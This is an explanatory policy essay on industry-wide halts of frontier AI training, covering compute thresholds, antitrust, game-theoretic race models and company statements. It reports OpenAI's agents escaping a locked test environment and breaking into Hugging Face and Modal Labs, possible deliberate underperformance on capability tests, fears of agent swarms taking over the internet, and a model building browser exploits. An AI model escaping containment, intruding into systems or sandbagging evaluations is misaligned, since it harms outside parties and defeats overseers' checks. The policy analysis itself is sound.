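# Industry-wide AI halts: domestic rivals, foreign competitors and antitrust law

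## What is an industry-wide AI halt, and whom would it bind?

An industry-wide AI halt stops specified AI development at the same time at every company in a country that could do it. It usually targets the training of models stronger than any that exist today. The United States has never ordered such a halt. Supporters argue that AI capabilities are advancing faster than safety research and regulation, and that a halt would give both time to catch up.

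The idea reached a wide public in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with dangers from powerful technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead (2026) argues that this was because no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a similar request, signing a petition that urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

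### Frontier training runs and the companies behind them

To train a large AI model, a company runs thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, adjusting the billions of numbers (the weights) that determine how the model responds. Developers then refine the model further, for instance by having it attempt tasks and rewarding its successes. A frontier training run aims to produce a model at or near the highest current level of capability.

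Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the number of elementary calculations it takes. The research group Epoch AI estimates that this number has grown about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. The largest run it had on record by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Dror Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, estimates that the most expensive runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. Few companies can afford such a run, which is a large part of why a halt is conceivable.

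A frontier developer is a company that trains models at this level. For the American ones, a reasonable starting list is the set of companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Zachary Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, names them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. (The accord itself halts nothing. It is a voluntary document that recommends internal controls, a dedicated safety team, outside auditors and a board committee, as Maria Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes.)

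The list needs some adjusting. Nvidia matters here mostly because it makes the chips the others train on. Microsoft did not sign, but it probably belongs near the edge of the group because it agreed in May 2026, along with Google and xAI, to show the government early versions of its models before release (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which some reports call SpaceXAI, are at the center. Leaders of these four publicly discussed a joint slowdown in September 2026, and consumers promptly sued the companies over it (Kaitlyn Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*).

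The main followers abroad are Chinese, among them DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax. They have published many of their models as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run or retrain. A leader's lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the American lead over China at about four to eight months in August 2026. It also estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the output of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The United States also has an advantage in hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up there, compared with about 10% in China.

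### Halt, pause and pacing

News coverage uses terms such as "halt" and "pause" almost interchangeably, but people who support one often reject another. A halt is a stop to specified development, whether a government orders it or companies agree on it. A pause is a halt meant to be temporary, with a stated condition for resuming. In an essay that Felstead quotes, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The 2023 letter included an end date but very little else of this kind.

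Pacing means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without stopping training altogether. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports pacing but not a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) says that pacing "does not mean halting model training". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published two months later, calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, but asks for legislation to slow it down.

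In practice, the difference between a slowdown and a halt is a matter of degree. One of the AI Futures Project's designs would have the government require each frontier developer to spend at least 70% of its computing power on running finished models for outside customers, and at least 25% on safety research whose results it must publish. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, so development would continue slowly. If the customers' share were raised to 100%, the company would keep its revenue, any chips that customers didn't need would sit idle, and no frontier training could happen. The AI Futures Project calls this version a pause and treats it as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

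### Four routes to a stop

A company can stop voluntarily. OpenAI did so briefly in July 2026, after its AI agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Joe Carlsmith, who writes on AI risk and works at Anthropic, distinguishes two kinds of such decisions by what the company gives up. A company "burning a lead" slows down only while it remains in front, so the time it gains is limited by the size of its lead. A company "dropping out of the race" stops even though others will pass it, and the remaining companies pose the same dangers as before.

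The next route is an agreement with rivals. Felstead summarizes one that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have worked out in some detail. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the problem is understood and the models meet safety thresholds set in advance. The companies could do this voluntarily, through separate contracts with a shared auditor, or under a formal agreement with one another.

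Antitrust law is especially relevant to a halt that companies agree on among themselves. The law aims to keep companies competing, on the theory that buyers then get better products at lower prices, so it restricts agreements between competitors to produce less. An agreement to stop developing new models has that form, whatever the companies' motive, but a company that decides on its own to stop has made no such agreement.

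Governments can also order a stop. A selective order binds one company and leaves its rivals free, as would have happened if a regulator had responded to the July breach by ordering only OpenAI to stop training. An industry-wide order binds every domestic frontier developer at the same time. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about using domestic regulation to restrain several companies at once, because states ordinarily solve coordination problems that private actors won't solve themselves. Regulation also removes most of the antitrust difficulty because, in Felstead's analysis, companies that obey a binding law are plainly not conspiring.

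The difference between the two kinds of order matters because of conditional compliance, the willingness to obey or to stop only if rivals are also bound and seen to stop. Suppose a company has a four-month lead over its nearest American rival, and a regulator orders it alone to stop for six months. By the fifth month the rival is ahead, so the company has good reason to fight the order in court and to look for work that the order doesn't quite cover. If the regulator instead stops all the American developers for the same six months, the company keeps its four-month lead, and it complies. The company's view of the danger is the same in both cases. Anthropic described its own position in roughly these terms in June 2026.

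Companies can't easily see whether a rival has stopped training, because the training takes place inside the rival's data centers. The leading proposal for checking is the embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer with staff-like access to a developer who checks whether it keeps its commitments. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

### What an order has to cover

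An order that applies to "all frontier developers" can still leave a serious competitor free to continue, depending on how it defines the covered activity and companies. A company that will comply only if its rivals are also bound will look for such gaps in both its own obligations and theirs.

The most obvious way to write the order is to ban training runs above a set number of FLOP, so that a company knows before it starts whether a run is legal. The number is hard to choose. A threshold of 5×10²⁶ FLOP would cover only the very largest runs and might bind a single developer, which would in effect make the order selective. Lowering it to 10²⁶ would still permit some frontier training. Anthropic disclosed in late 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that many used considerably less. In *backslashN's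 Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer backslashN (2026) read this as bad news for any scheme that relies on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that the figures are consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more. Even if they did, a company under a 10²⁶ limit could lawfully train models of the kind that made up most of Anthropic's releases that year.

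At 10²⁵ FLOP, the order covers far more than frontier models. Epoch AI's list of models above that threshold includes Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, at an estimated 1.6×10²⁵, and Aramco Metabrain AI, built by a Saudi oil company, at 1.1×10²⁵. At thresholds well below the frontier, such as 10²³ FLOP, a regulator could not be sure how many models there are, since Epoch AI warns that the true number of published models could easily be four times its projections.

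A capability threshold avoids some of this because it depends on what a model can do rather than how much computing went into it. But a regulator can only test a model that already exists, so it can detect forbidden training only after it has happened. The AI Futures Project also thinks companies might deliberately make their models underperform on the tests, though auditors could probably catch this by retraining the models on the tested tasks. The project prefers a scheme in which outside assessors estimate the risk each company creates and the government sets a maximum, but it worries that a hostile government could use these estimates, which depend on judgment, to punish a company it dislikes. Such a rule could cover the whole industry on paper but be applied selectively, whereas limits on computing apply to all frontier developers alike.

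Internal research is probably the largest gap. A company gains from a better model long before the public sees it, especially if the model helps to build its successor. If the order covers only releases, companies can keep competing to build better models internally, so the AI Futures Project's pause also covers internal models. When comparing research spending with the cost of final training runs, Epoch AI assumes that companies do the research computing for a model several months before its release. Covering final training runs is not enough either, because developers also learn from experiments, each of which may be small. Even under the AI Futures Project's strictest rule, where all computing power goes to customers, human researchers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, and companies might stockpile training data before the halt. A company could also have an outside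 customer generate that data on its models and then buy it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data, with auditors inside the companies to check.

A halt can stop an open-weight developer from training its next model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Anyone with enough chips can train an open-weight model further, and if the order counts only the new computing, that extra training may fall well below the threshold. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, one such model, the Chinese GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Whoever drafts the order must therefore decide whether it covers publishing the weights of finished models and retraining models that someone else made.

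A halt might also bind cloud providers, which rent out chips by the hour, because developers can train on machines they don't own. If the order bound only developers, the regulator would depend on their own reports of what they ran and where. Requiring cloud providers to identify large customers and report their use would create a second, independent record. But each provider sees only its own share of the work. Epoch AI names spreading training across more clusters as one way for developers to keep scaling up, and a run split among three providers might look unremarkable to each of them, so someone would have to combine their records. Even the combined records would miss chips that no inspector knows about, which the AI Futures Project calls "dark compute".

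New entrants are easy to overlook because they may not exist when the government issues the order. Legislators tend to exempt small companies from AI rules, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes bills that apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Such exemptions make sense for paperwork but are risky for a halt, because revenue is a poor guide to what a company can train. A start-up with no sales and a few hundred million dollars from investors could pay for a training run near the frontier. Researchers whose employer has stopped would have a reason to found one, and investors would have a reason to back it, because every established competitor would be halted. An order that applies to anyone who starts a forbidden run would close this gap, but it would also cover companies too small to have a compliance department.

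## Why might a company stop more readily if its domestic rivals must stop too?

Imagine two companies that develop AI at about the same pace, each deciding whether to keep racing or stop. If both race, each gets a payoff of 2, because they share the market but run a considerable risk of disaster. If both stop, each gets 3, because they still share the market at lower risk. If only one stops, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. These invented numbers represent everything a company's leaders care about, including profit and survival.

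Both companies prefer stopping together to racing together, but each does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival races, a company gets 2 from racing and 0 from stopping. If the rival stops, the company gets 4 from racing and 3 from stopping. In game theory, this makes racing a "dominant" strategy and the game a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, Axios called the AI industry's situation a prisoner's dilemma.

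A company ordered to stop weighs what it would gain by racing against the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the fine. Under a selective order, the rival keeps racing, so the company gains 2 by disobeying, and the expected penalty must exceed 2 to deter it. Under an industry-wide order, a company that is sure its rival will stop gains only 1 by disobeying, so the expected penalty only has to exceed 1. If the fine is 10, the regulator must catch more than one violation in five under the selective order, but only more than one in ten under the industry-wide order.

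This is the basic argument for stopping everyone at once, and it depends on how sure each company is that its rival will obey. Let q be the probability a company assigns to its rival obeying. Stopping yields 3q on average, while racing yields 4q + 2(1 − q), minus the expected penalty. The company therefore stops if the expected penalty exceeds 2 − q. If the expected penalty is 1.5, the company obeys only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to obey, and the rival reasons the same way. It is then stable for both companies to obey or for both to ignore the order, and passing the law doesn't by itself settle which happens.

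### When stopping everyone makes cheating pay more

In this example, a company gains less by cheating while its rival stops (4 − 3 = 1) than it loses by stopping alone (2 − 0 = 2). An industry-wide order lowers the required penalty only when this is true, and it may well not be true outside the example.

Suppose that racing alone is worth 6 instead of 4, perhaps because AI now does much of the research and a company that trains alone for six months pulls far ahead. A company then gains 3 by cheating on a stopped rival, but only 2 by ignoring a selective order. A penalty of 2.5 would stop a company whose rival is racing but not one whose rival has stopped. Reassurance therefore backfires, because the more certain a company is that its rival has stopped, the more it expects to gain by racing.

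*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It models AI companies competing for a commercial prize, where their chances depend only on who is ahead and by how much. If everyone slows down equally, nobody's rank changes, so a company can still improve its odds by cheating and advancing in secret. With Gan's numbers, a company that gets a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time rather than a third of the time. The temptation to cheat probably grows during a long halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes this point about countries, arguing that computing power keeps accumulating during a pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the level where the frontier was frozen.

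Companies use new AI models internally before outsiders see them, which can make mutual restraint harder to sustain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change their speed of development at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the stronger AI model gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. In one version, each company sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys what it has built. A company can therefore break from mutual restraint and build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the lag is short enough. At high levels, it lasts however long the lag is, because a company that raced ahead would be too likely to destroy its own profits.

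An industry-wide halt might need closer inspection than a selective order, which is one argument for embedded evaluators. But a company that has stopped has a strong reason to report a rival that hasn't, and this could partly offset the need for inspection by raising the chance of detection.

### If neither company wants to race alone

The examples so far assume that each company would want to race even if the other held back. A company whose leaders take catastrophic risk seriously might not. Carlsmith illustrates this with two countries, but the reasoning also applies to companies. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if the company builds superintelligent AI first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the competitor is going to rush anyway, rushing lowers the risk from 60% to 50%, and the company would also prefer to win. If the competitor holds back, rushing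 raises the risk from 10% to 50%. The company's best choice may then be to do whatever its competitor does.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Suppose each company gets 4 if both stop and 2 if both race, while a company that races alone gets 3 and one that stops alone gets 0. A company that is sure its rival will stop prefers to stop too, even without a penalty for racing. If it thinks its rival will stop with probability q, it expects 4q from stopping and 3q + 2(1 − q) from racing, so it stops if q is at least two-thirds.

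Two-thirds is a lot of confidence to have in a competitor, but even a fine far too small to work in the prisoner's dilemma can help here. An expected penalty of 0.5 lowers the confidence needed from two-thirds to one-half. Each company also knows that the other faces the same penalty, which should make it more confident that the other will stop. A selective order leaves the rival free to race, so the penalty must still exceed 2.

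| | Prisoner's dilemma | Larger prize for racing alone | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Race alone | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty needed if the rival races | above 2 | above 2 | above 2 |
| Penalty needed if the rival is sure to stop | above 1 | above 3 | none |

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that which of these games AI companies are playing depends on how dangerous further development is relative to the profit from it. At low risk, a company keeps developing whatever its rival does, but at high risk it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. The same two companies could therefore move from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game as their models become more dangerous, even if the law doesn't change.

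*Cooperating against Catastrophe* quantifies a similar transition. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development. If the rate of disaster, suitably averaged, is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing forever is no longer stable. Between these values, both racing and restraint are stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. Its width is (1 − g)β, so the more a rival's progress lowers a company's profits, the wider the range in which the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other. I suspect a halt order covering both companies helps most in this range, because it gives them the same reason to expect restraint.

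Companies that would all like to stop may still keep going because of what they expect each other to do. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies in which a company that stops cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If news travels slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. If it travels quickly, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second and waits for confirmation that the other has stopped. If each company suspects strongly enough that the other would never stop, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium. A common deadline would largely remove the waiting problem, because neither company would have to stop first.

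Some companies fit neither game. A chief executive who thinks the risks are imaginary will race whatever the others do, and Carlsmith notes that such actors wouldn't want a joint slowdown either. That company would rather both raced than both stopped, so only the penalty gives it a reason to stop.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety, each of which corresponds to a number in these examples. A company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts its rival more (a higher q), gains more from mutual cooperation, loses less by cooperating alone, gains less by exploiting a cooperative rival, or expects mutual defection to be worse. An industry-wide order mainly works by raising trust and, through fines, reducing the gain from exploiting a rival. It does little to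 change how bad the companies think a race would be.

They wrote about spending on safety rather than stopping. They also note that companies interact repeatedly, so each can later punish another for cheating. But very rapid progress would weaken this deterrent. If a company expects six months of cheating to decide the contest, it has little reason to fear later retaliation.

### More companies, and what they know about each other

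There are more than two frontier developers, and the number matters. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race among n teams. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the project succeeds rather than ending in disaster. A team can therefore improve its chance of winning by cutting precautions, but doing so makes disaster more likely if it wins. The model also includes "enmity", or how much each team minds another team's success.

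When no team knows any team's skill, including its own, adding teams reduces safety. If skill ranges from 0 to 2 and enmity is at its maximum, 1, the formulas give no risk with two teams and a 60% risk with five. Adding teams also raises the risk when every team's skill is public. It lowers the risk when each team knows just its own skill and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

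Surprisingly, the risk of disaster rises as teams know more about their own and each other's skill. With two teams and the same numbers, the risk is zero if nobody knows any team's skill, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone's is public. A team that learns its competitor is close in skill has a reason to take more risk.

I don't think this counts against inspecting AI companies during a halt. In this model, each team chooses its precautions once and can't respond to restraint by others. The information in the model is also about how capable a rival is, whereas a company deciding whether to keep obeying a halt needs to know whether its rival is still training. An inspector could check this without publishing anyone's capabilities.

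Gan also finds that adding competitors can make each company move faster, but for different reasons. Each company gets the whole benefit of its own speed but takes account of only part of the danger that speed creates, and each new competitor is another rival to win the prize from. In the main version of the model, companies devote 11% of their computing power to making AI more capable when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the maximum allowed, when there are four. This version assumes that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each company instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, individual companies may slow down as more join, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

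Gan also uses the model to compare one company's restraint with a rule for all. Three companies racing at full speed face a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If one company cuts its capability research almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three make the same cut, it falls to 6%. One company acting alone thus achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule achieves, and it loses its competitive position. Gan presents the numbers as an illustration rather than an estimate, and the reductions are smaller if the starting risk is lower. At a starting risk of 25%, the common rule removes 21 percentage points rather than 69. Still, the comparison shows why even a company that cares mainly about safety could refuse to stop alone but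 accept a rule for everyone.

### Compliance that is partly voluntary

Governments have long relied on people who will contribute if others do. Margaret Levi, a political scientist, describes paying taxes as "quasi-voluntary compliance" in *Of Rule and Revenue*, a history of how states raise taxes, because people choose to pay but the state punishes those it catches not paying. They keep choosing to pay as long as they believe that the government will keep its side of the bargain and that other taxpayers are paying too.

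Punishment deters people who would otherwise cheat and reassures everyone else that cheats won't take advantage of them. In the assurance game, a small fine works mostly by reassurance. A company is willing to stop only if its rival does, and the fine can persuade it that the rival will.

The authorities may not have to use the punishment often. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, describes a pyramid of measures that begins with persuasion and education and ends with coercion. Taxpayers know that the coercion exists, and a tax authority they regard as legitimate can usually win compliance without using it. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, also connect a government's legitimacy with quasi-voluntary compliance, both in paying taxes and in enlisting for military service. Enlistment is perhaps the closer comparison to an AI halt, since the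 burden on each person is large and unequal treatment causes particular resentment.

A halt is more vulnerable to cheating than a tax is, because one evader among four or five frontier developers could overtake all the others, while one among millions of taxpayers makes no noticeable difference to the rest. A single credible rumor of secret training might therefore end every developer's willingness to comply. A company would also have good reason to stop cooperating if the government kept extending the halt after the companies had met the stated condition for resuming, or if it quietly excused a favored competitor.

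A private agreement lacks this kind of enforcement unless the companies create it themselves. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a contract binds only those who sign it and is weakest when stopping would be most expensive, because a company can withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere. As a partial remedy, it suggests that funders, insurers, cloud providers and customers make outside supervision a condition of doing business. In the two-company example, losing their business would act like a fine, and a company that depends on rented chips or regular fundraising might fear it more than an actual fine.

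### Leaders and laggards

Unlike the two companies in the examples, real companies are not identical, and a freeze affects them differently because it keeps each one in its current position.

The incentives in the earlier prisoner's dilemma change if stopping together gives the leader 4 and the laggard 2, instead of 3 each, and the other payoffs stay the same. The leader then gains nothing by cheating while the laggard stops, since it gets 4 either way, so even a tiny penalty will deter it. The laggard gains 2 by cheating, since it gets 2 if both stop and 4 if it races alone. It also gains 2 by racing when the leader races, so an industry-wide order is no easier to enforce against it than a selective one. The laggard doesn't prefer both stopping to both racing, because it gets 2 either way.

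A laggard in this position would have reason to challenge the order in court, or to ask for an exemption until it has caught up. It might much prefer an order against the leader alone, which would give it time to close the gap. A laggard that expects to fall further behind, however, might welcome a freeze. The leader would rather the order also covered the company just behind. It has a lot to gain from this if its lead is short, whereas with a long lead it can slow down alone for a while. Askell and colleagues argue that cooperation is harder when the frontrunners are closely matched, because each expects to gain more by exploiting the other's restraint. This is a problem for a halt, because companies most need one in close races.

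The leader could in principle compensate the laggard. Stopping together produces a total of 6 and racing together only 4, so if the leader gave the laggard 1 of its 4, both would again have 3 and prefer the halt. In practice, the leader might license its models to the laggard on good terms, or let the laggard train up to the leader's level before the halt begins.

The second of these is close to what happens in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when there is no government. In the stable pattern of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader waits while the company behind it keeps racing. Once they are level, both proceed at the pace of safety research. The leader waits only because it expects the follower to slow down after catching up. In one of their worked cases, waiting for a rival that never slows down earns the leader about 1.5% less than racing, so it races. Restraint between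 companies would thus tend to erase the leader's lead, which a government freeze preserves.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave differently when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a participant forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. But each unsafe choice also increased the risk of a setback for a participant who won or tied the race, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

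The experimenters found no significant difference in how safely people played at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, though they had expected safer play at 90%. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either, but their rivals' choices did. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, a rival's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a participant would choose unsafe in the next round, other things being equal. Participants who were behind tended to choose unsafe more often, and those who were ahead less often.

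The effect of the rival's behavior is the more reliable of these findings. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and it seems to have vanished or reversed for participants who had just chosen the unsafe option themselves. The experimenters also devised these analyses after their original predictions had failed. Setbacks in the game hurt only the person who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt others too. I think the experiment modestly supports the idea that people match what their rivals do, which an industry-wide halt relies on.

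### Employees, shareholders and lenders

Stopping would hurt a company in some ways even if its rivals stopped too. Many AI researchers receive part of their pay in shares, which are valuable largely because investors expect better models. Even an industry-wide halt would reduce the value of those shares. Staff can also put pressure on a company's leaders. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and Altman was back within days.

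A company that stops alone may also lose researchers, and their knowledge, to a competitor that is still training. It may then lack the people it needs to resume, while the competitor moves faster. An industry-wide order removes most of the jobs researchers could leave for, at least within the country. Companies could reduce the remaining risk by paying more in cash, buying back employees' shares before a halt, or having safety projects ready for people to join. Without such preparation, executives have a reason to avoid declaring that it is time to stop.

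Data centers create a similar cost. A company owes interest on the loans that paid for them whether or not it is training a model, and a halt delays the growth it was counting on. The damage is smaller if the company can keep selling access to its existing models or has other income. Google can draw on its advertising business, whereas a developer that depends on raising new money could quickly run short.

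If stopping lowers a company's payoff by an extra 1.5 in the original prisoner's dilemma, the expected penalty must exceed 3.5 if the rival races and 2.5 if the rival is sure to stop. An industry-wide order is still easier to enforce, by the same margin as before. But stopping together is now worth only 1.5 to each company, less than the 2 it gets from racing together, so both companies have an interest in defeating the order before it takes effect. They would have many allies, since about 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, according to a July 2026 Axios estimate.

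Researchers could also try to stop their companies through a threshold pledge. Each would promise to step away from work on AI capabilities for a set number of months, but only if enough colleagues across the leading companies made the same promise. A public tally would show how many had signed at each company, without naming the company. Nobody would have to act until the pledge reached its threshold, so nobody would stop alone. Stopping alone is the outcome that has a payoff of 0 in the assurance game and makes a willing participant hesitate.

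People could sign the pledge and keep working, and somebody would need to verify that the signatories are real employees without exposing them to their managers. Employees who walked out could also suffer serious personal consequences. For example, someone in the United States on an H-1B work visa who lost their job over a walkout would generally have 60 days to find a new sponsor. A walkout would also slow a company down less than it once would have. Axios reported that by June 2026, Anthropic's model was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code.

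## What have AI companies said they would do if rivals stopped, and what have they done?

OpenAI made the oldest promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

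The pledge doesn't depend on anyone else stopping, at home or abroad. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the rival's values are good enough and how close the rival is. Keeping the promise would also stop only OpenAI from competing. If it had joined forces with Anthropic in 2026, Google, xAI and the Chinese developers could all have carried on.

Later statements depend much more on what rivals do. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every other company and every other country would join it. Hassabis answered, "I think so." That condition is very demanding, because it fails if a single company or country refuses. The question also assumed that Hassabis would know the others were going to stop, so his answer doesn't address how they could prove it.

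Amodei said at the same meeting that he would also like more time, but that rivals abroad were building at a similar pace. He suggested that without those rivals, the matter would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that Amodei considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible at the time because autocracies would continue regardless.

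Anthropic's public position had changed by June 4, when the Anthropic Institute, a research group within the company, published an essay on AI systems that help build their successors. According to Axios, the essay made Anthropic the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic's condition for pausing was nearly as broad as Hassabis's, but it added that companies would have to be able to verify that the others were holding back.

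### The staff statement and the three-step plan

On July 28, employees of the leading American developers published "Pacing the Frontier", the petition for an international framework. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. According to the policy researchers Fist and Khan, the total later passed 1,300, and the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted messages of support. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

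The signatories asked for less than some of the coverage suggested. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the statement asks for help developing the "technical and governance tools" to slow the whole frontier later, and doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause, with a third party to support it when the time came, rather than a pause itself.

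Pachocki went further in a post that *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted in early September. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established". On this view, companies would slow down before agreeing on common standards, whereas most of the other statements envisage the reverse.

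Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer admits them on a continuing basis.
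- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei noted that some forms of this are legally difficult and need government support.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Of the three steps, Anthropic committed itself only to the one involving evaluators. Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that the other two are requests to everyone else. Amodei did not promise that Anthropic would slow down by a given amount once OpenAI or Google did.

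However, he narrowed the condition by writing that the steps need not happen strictly in order, so developers in the democratic countries could limit their pace before China agreed to anything. In January he had treated foreign rivals as a reason not to slow down at all, but by September he thought a coordinated slowdown could preserve the American lead.

Altman replied the same day, agreeing on the need for pacing and writing of the evaluators that "we will do the same" (post reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, who owns xAI, also agreed (CNA, 2026, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed within hours, and names Nvidia's Jensen Huang as the dissenter.

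Huang's dissent fits Nvidia's market position. Nvidia sells chips to all the developers, so it would lose sales under a common halt even if the burden fell evenly on them. It might lose less if only one customer stopped.

| Statement | Who else must act | Proof | What the speaker would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Nobody, but a careful rival must be close to AGI | OpenAI's own judgment | Stop competing and help the rival |
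| Hassabis, January 2026 | Every company and every country | Taken for granted | Support a pause |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Frontier developers worldwide | Restraint that others can verify | Join a coordinated slowdown or pause |
| Staff, July 2026 | Governments, then the whole frontier | Tools that nobody has built yet | Support preparations |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Developers in democracies, then other states | Embedded evaluators | Admit evaluators now, and seek common limits |
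| Altman, September 2026 | Nobody | Embedded evaluators | Admit evaluators |

### Safety frameworks that loosen when a rival moves first

The companies have also written that they may relax their own safeguards if a rival is less careful than they are. They say this in their safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it will apply.

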